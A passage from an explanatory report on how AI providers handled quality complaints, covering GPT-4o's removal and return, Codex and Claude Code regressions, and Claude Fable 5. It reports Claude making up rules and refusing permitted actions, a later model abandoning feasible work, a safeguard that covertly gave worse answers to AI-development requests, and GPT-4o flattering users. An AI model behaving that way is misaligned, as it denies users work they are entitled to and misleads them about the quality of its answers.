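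OpenAI presented GPT-5 as combining the best of its earlier models, but many users wanted GPT-4o back. Willison quotes one who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and role-play, and did not consider GPT-5's strength in coding a substitute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the next day to bring GPT-4o back. By 12 August, it was available by default to all paying users, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

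These users' requirements may not have changed. The new model met some people's requirements better and other people's worse, and an average can hide the decline. For example, if the share of acceptable answers rises from 88% to 92% for 95% of users and falls from 88% to 50% for the rest, the overall share still rises to 89.9%. GPT-4o's warmth may also have been one of the unstated requirements discussed earlier.

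OpenAI's standard for the model's behaviour was changing, but not in the way these users wanted. Shortly before the launch, the company had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the behaviour users missed may therefore have been close to what OpenAI was trying to remove.

GPT-5 also drew complaints that were not about style. Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which Altman said that the autoswitcher, which chose a version of GPT-5 for each request, had broken for part of launch day and made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI could repair this fault in the served system without bringing back GPT-4o.

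On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after the model's return. It said that users had valued GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative ideas, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. By then, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher.

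Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the API was again unaffected. Fifteen days is short notice. Later in 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

### Complaints about two programming agents

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team of engineers investigated for a week and found no single large fault. One bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it.

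People had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting more external tools, and more sessions relied on *compaction*, in which the model summarises a conversation that has become too long and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises. As in the assistant example, average results could therefore have got worse even if the model had stayed the same. OpenAI had encouraged the use of compaction by introducing it, but didn't publish how much the share of sessions using it rose, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the decline this explains.

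Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had more definite causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes to the product.

| In effect | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waiting times | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
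| 26 March to 10 April | Deleted old reasoning when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to save time and cost | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | One coding-quality evaluation fell by 3% |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly worse results in internal tests in exchange for much shorter waits, and it explained the decision in the product. But it misjudged what users wanted. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so telling them about the option didn't undo the effect of changing the default.

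The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce internally, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The third change had gone through several weeks of testing, but the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a wider range of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to see what each did.

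None of this affected the API, so a customer who tested the same Claude model through it every day would have seen no change while Claude Code got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models had not caused the problems.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for silently degrading the product and taking seven weeks to explain why. The seven-week figure is accurate if counted from 4 March, but "silently" is unfair to the first change. A more serious concern is that Anthropic had promised better tests after the server faults, yet its tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and it again had trouble telling reports of a real fault from the usual complaints. That promise was mainly about servers, however, and the new faults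 were in the software around the model.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce quality, and more of its staff will use the exact version customers get. OpenAI had made a similar change for Codex, moving all its employees to the external setup during the investigation.

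### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In its April account, Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. In June 2026, however, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the model's documentation did not disclose the safeguard, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that it was disclosed on page 13 of the system card and that this passage started the protests.

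Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible within two days. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), cites Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard had affected about 0.03% of traffic. Monitoring average quality would have been unlikely to detect a change that affected so little traffic.

The same report says that on 28 November 2026, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. He suggested that complaints about unfinished tasks might come from Claude's excessive caution, because during long jobs it sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses permitted actions.

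Anthropic had measured a related problem in its own tests. In open-ended research tasks, Claude Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions could reduce these early stops. The results confirm the behaviour but don't show what caused any particular user's complaint. Anthropic asked affected users to send in their session identifiers.

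### Requests, served models and requirements

| Incident | What moved | Who or what raised the alarm | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | Served model; requests for personal advice had also grown | User feedback and early usage | 3 to 4 days until the rollback began |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Served model | Users | 30 days until the first fix |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Served model, which failed a requirement that some users already held | Users | 5 days until its return for all paying users |
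| Decline in Codex | Requests, plus small faults in the served model | Users | No single change to reverse |
| Decline in Claude Code | Served model; Anthropic also misjudged a requirement | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | Served model | Readers of the system card | 2 days |

The served model changed in every case, usually in one step, and the provider could normally reverse the change once it had found it. How long it took to find the change depended largely on how easily the provider could connect complaints to it. The GPT-4o update had an obvious date and affected everybody. The routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests at first, and the later change that made it worse looked like routine maintenance.

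User requests played a clear part only in the GPT-4o and Codex incidents, and they didn't change overnight in either case. No provider attributed an incident to a sudden change in what users wanted. Such changes are less likely to lead to an incident report because they have no release date and give the provider nothing to roll back, so the lack of reports doesn't show that they are rare.

### What providers leave out

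OpenAI and Anthropic published all the accounts above and chose what to disclose and when. Most of these cases had drawn public complaints before the company explained them, so the accounts probably omit faults that users didn't notice or blamed on themselves. Updates that cause no incident get at most a few lines in the release notes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but the April rollback of one doesn't establish that one update in five fails or that the other four did no harm.

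The reports also contain few measurements of the damage. Anthropic's 16% is the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, and it doesn't measure how many of the resulting answers were bad. OpenAI didn't publish how often the model flattered users before and after its update. Outsiders can't check the explanations either, since they can't retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal. Even Anthropic couldn't reproduce its third server fault on Sonnet 4, and rolled the change back there as a precaution.

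It is even harder to tell whether the new release checks work. If OpenAI's sycophancy test blocks a flattering model next year, the model will not reach users, and OpenAI will have no incident to report.
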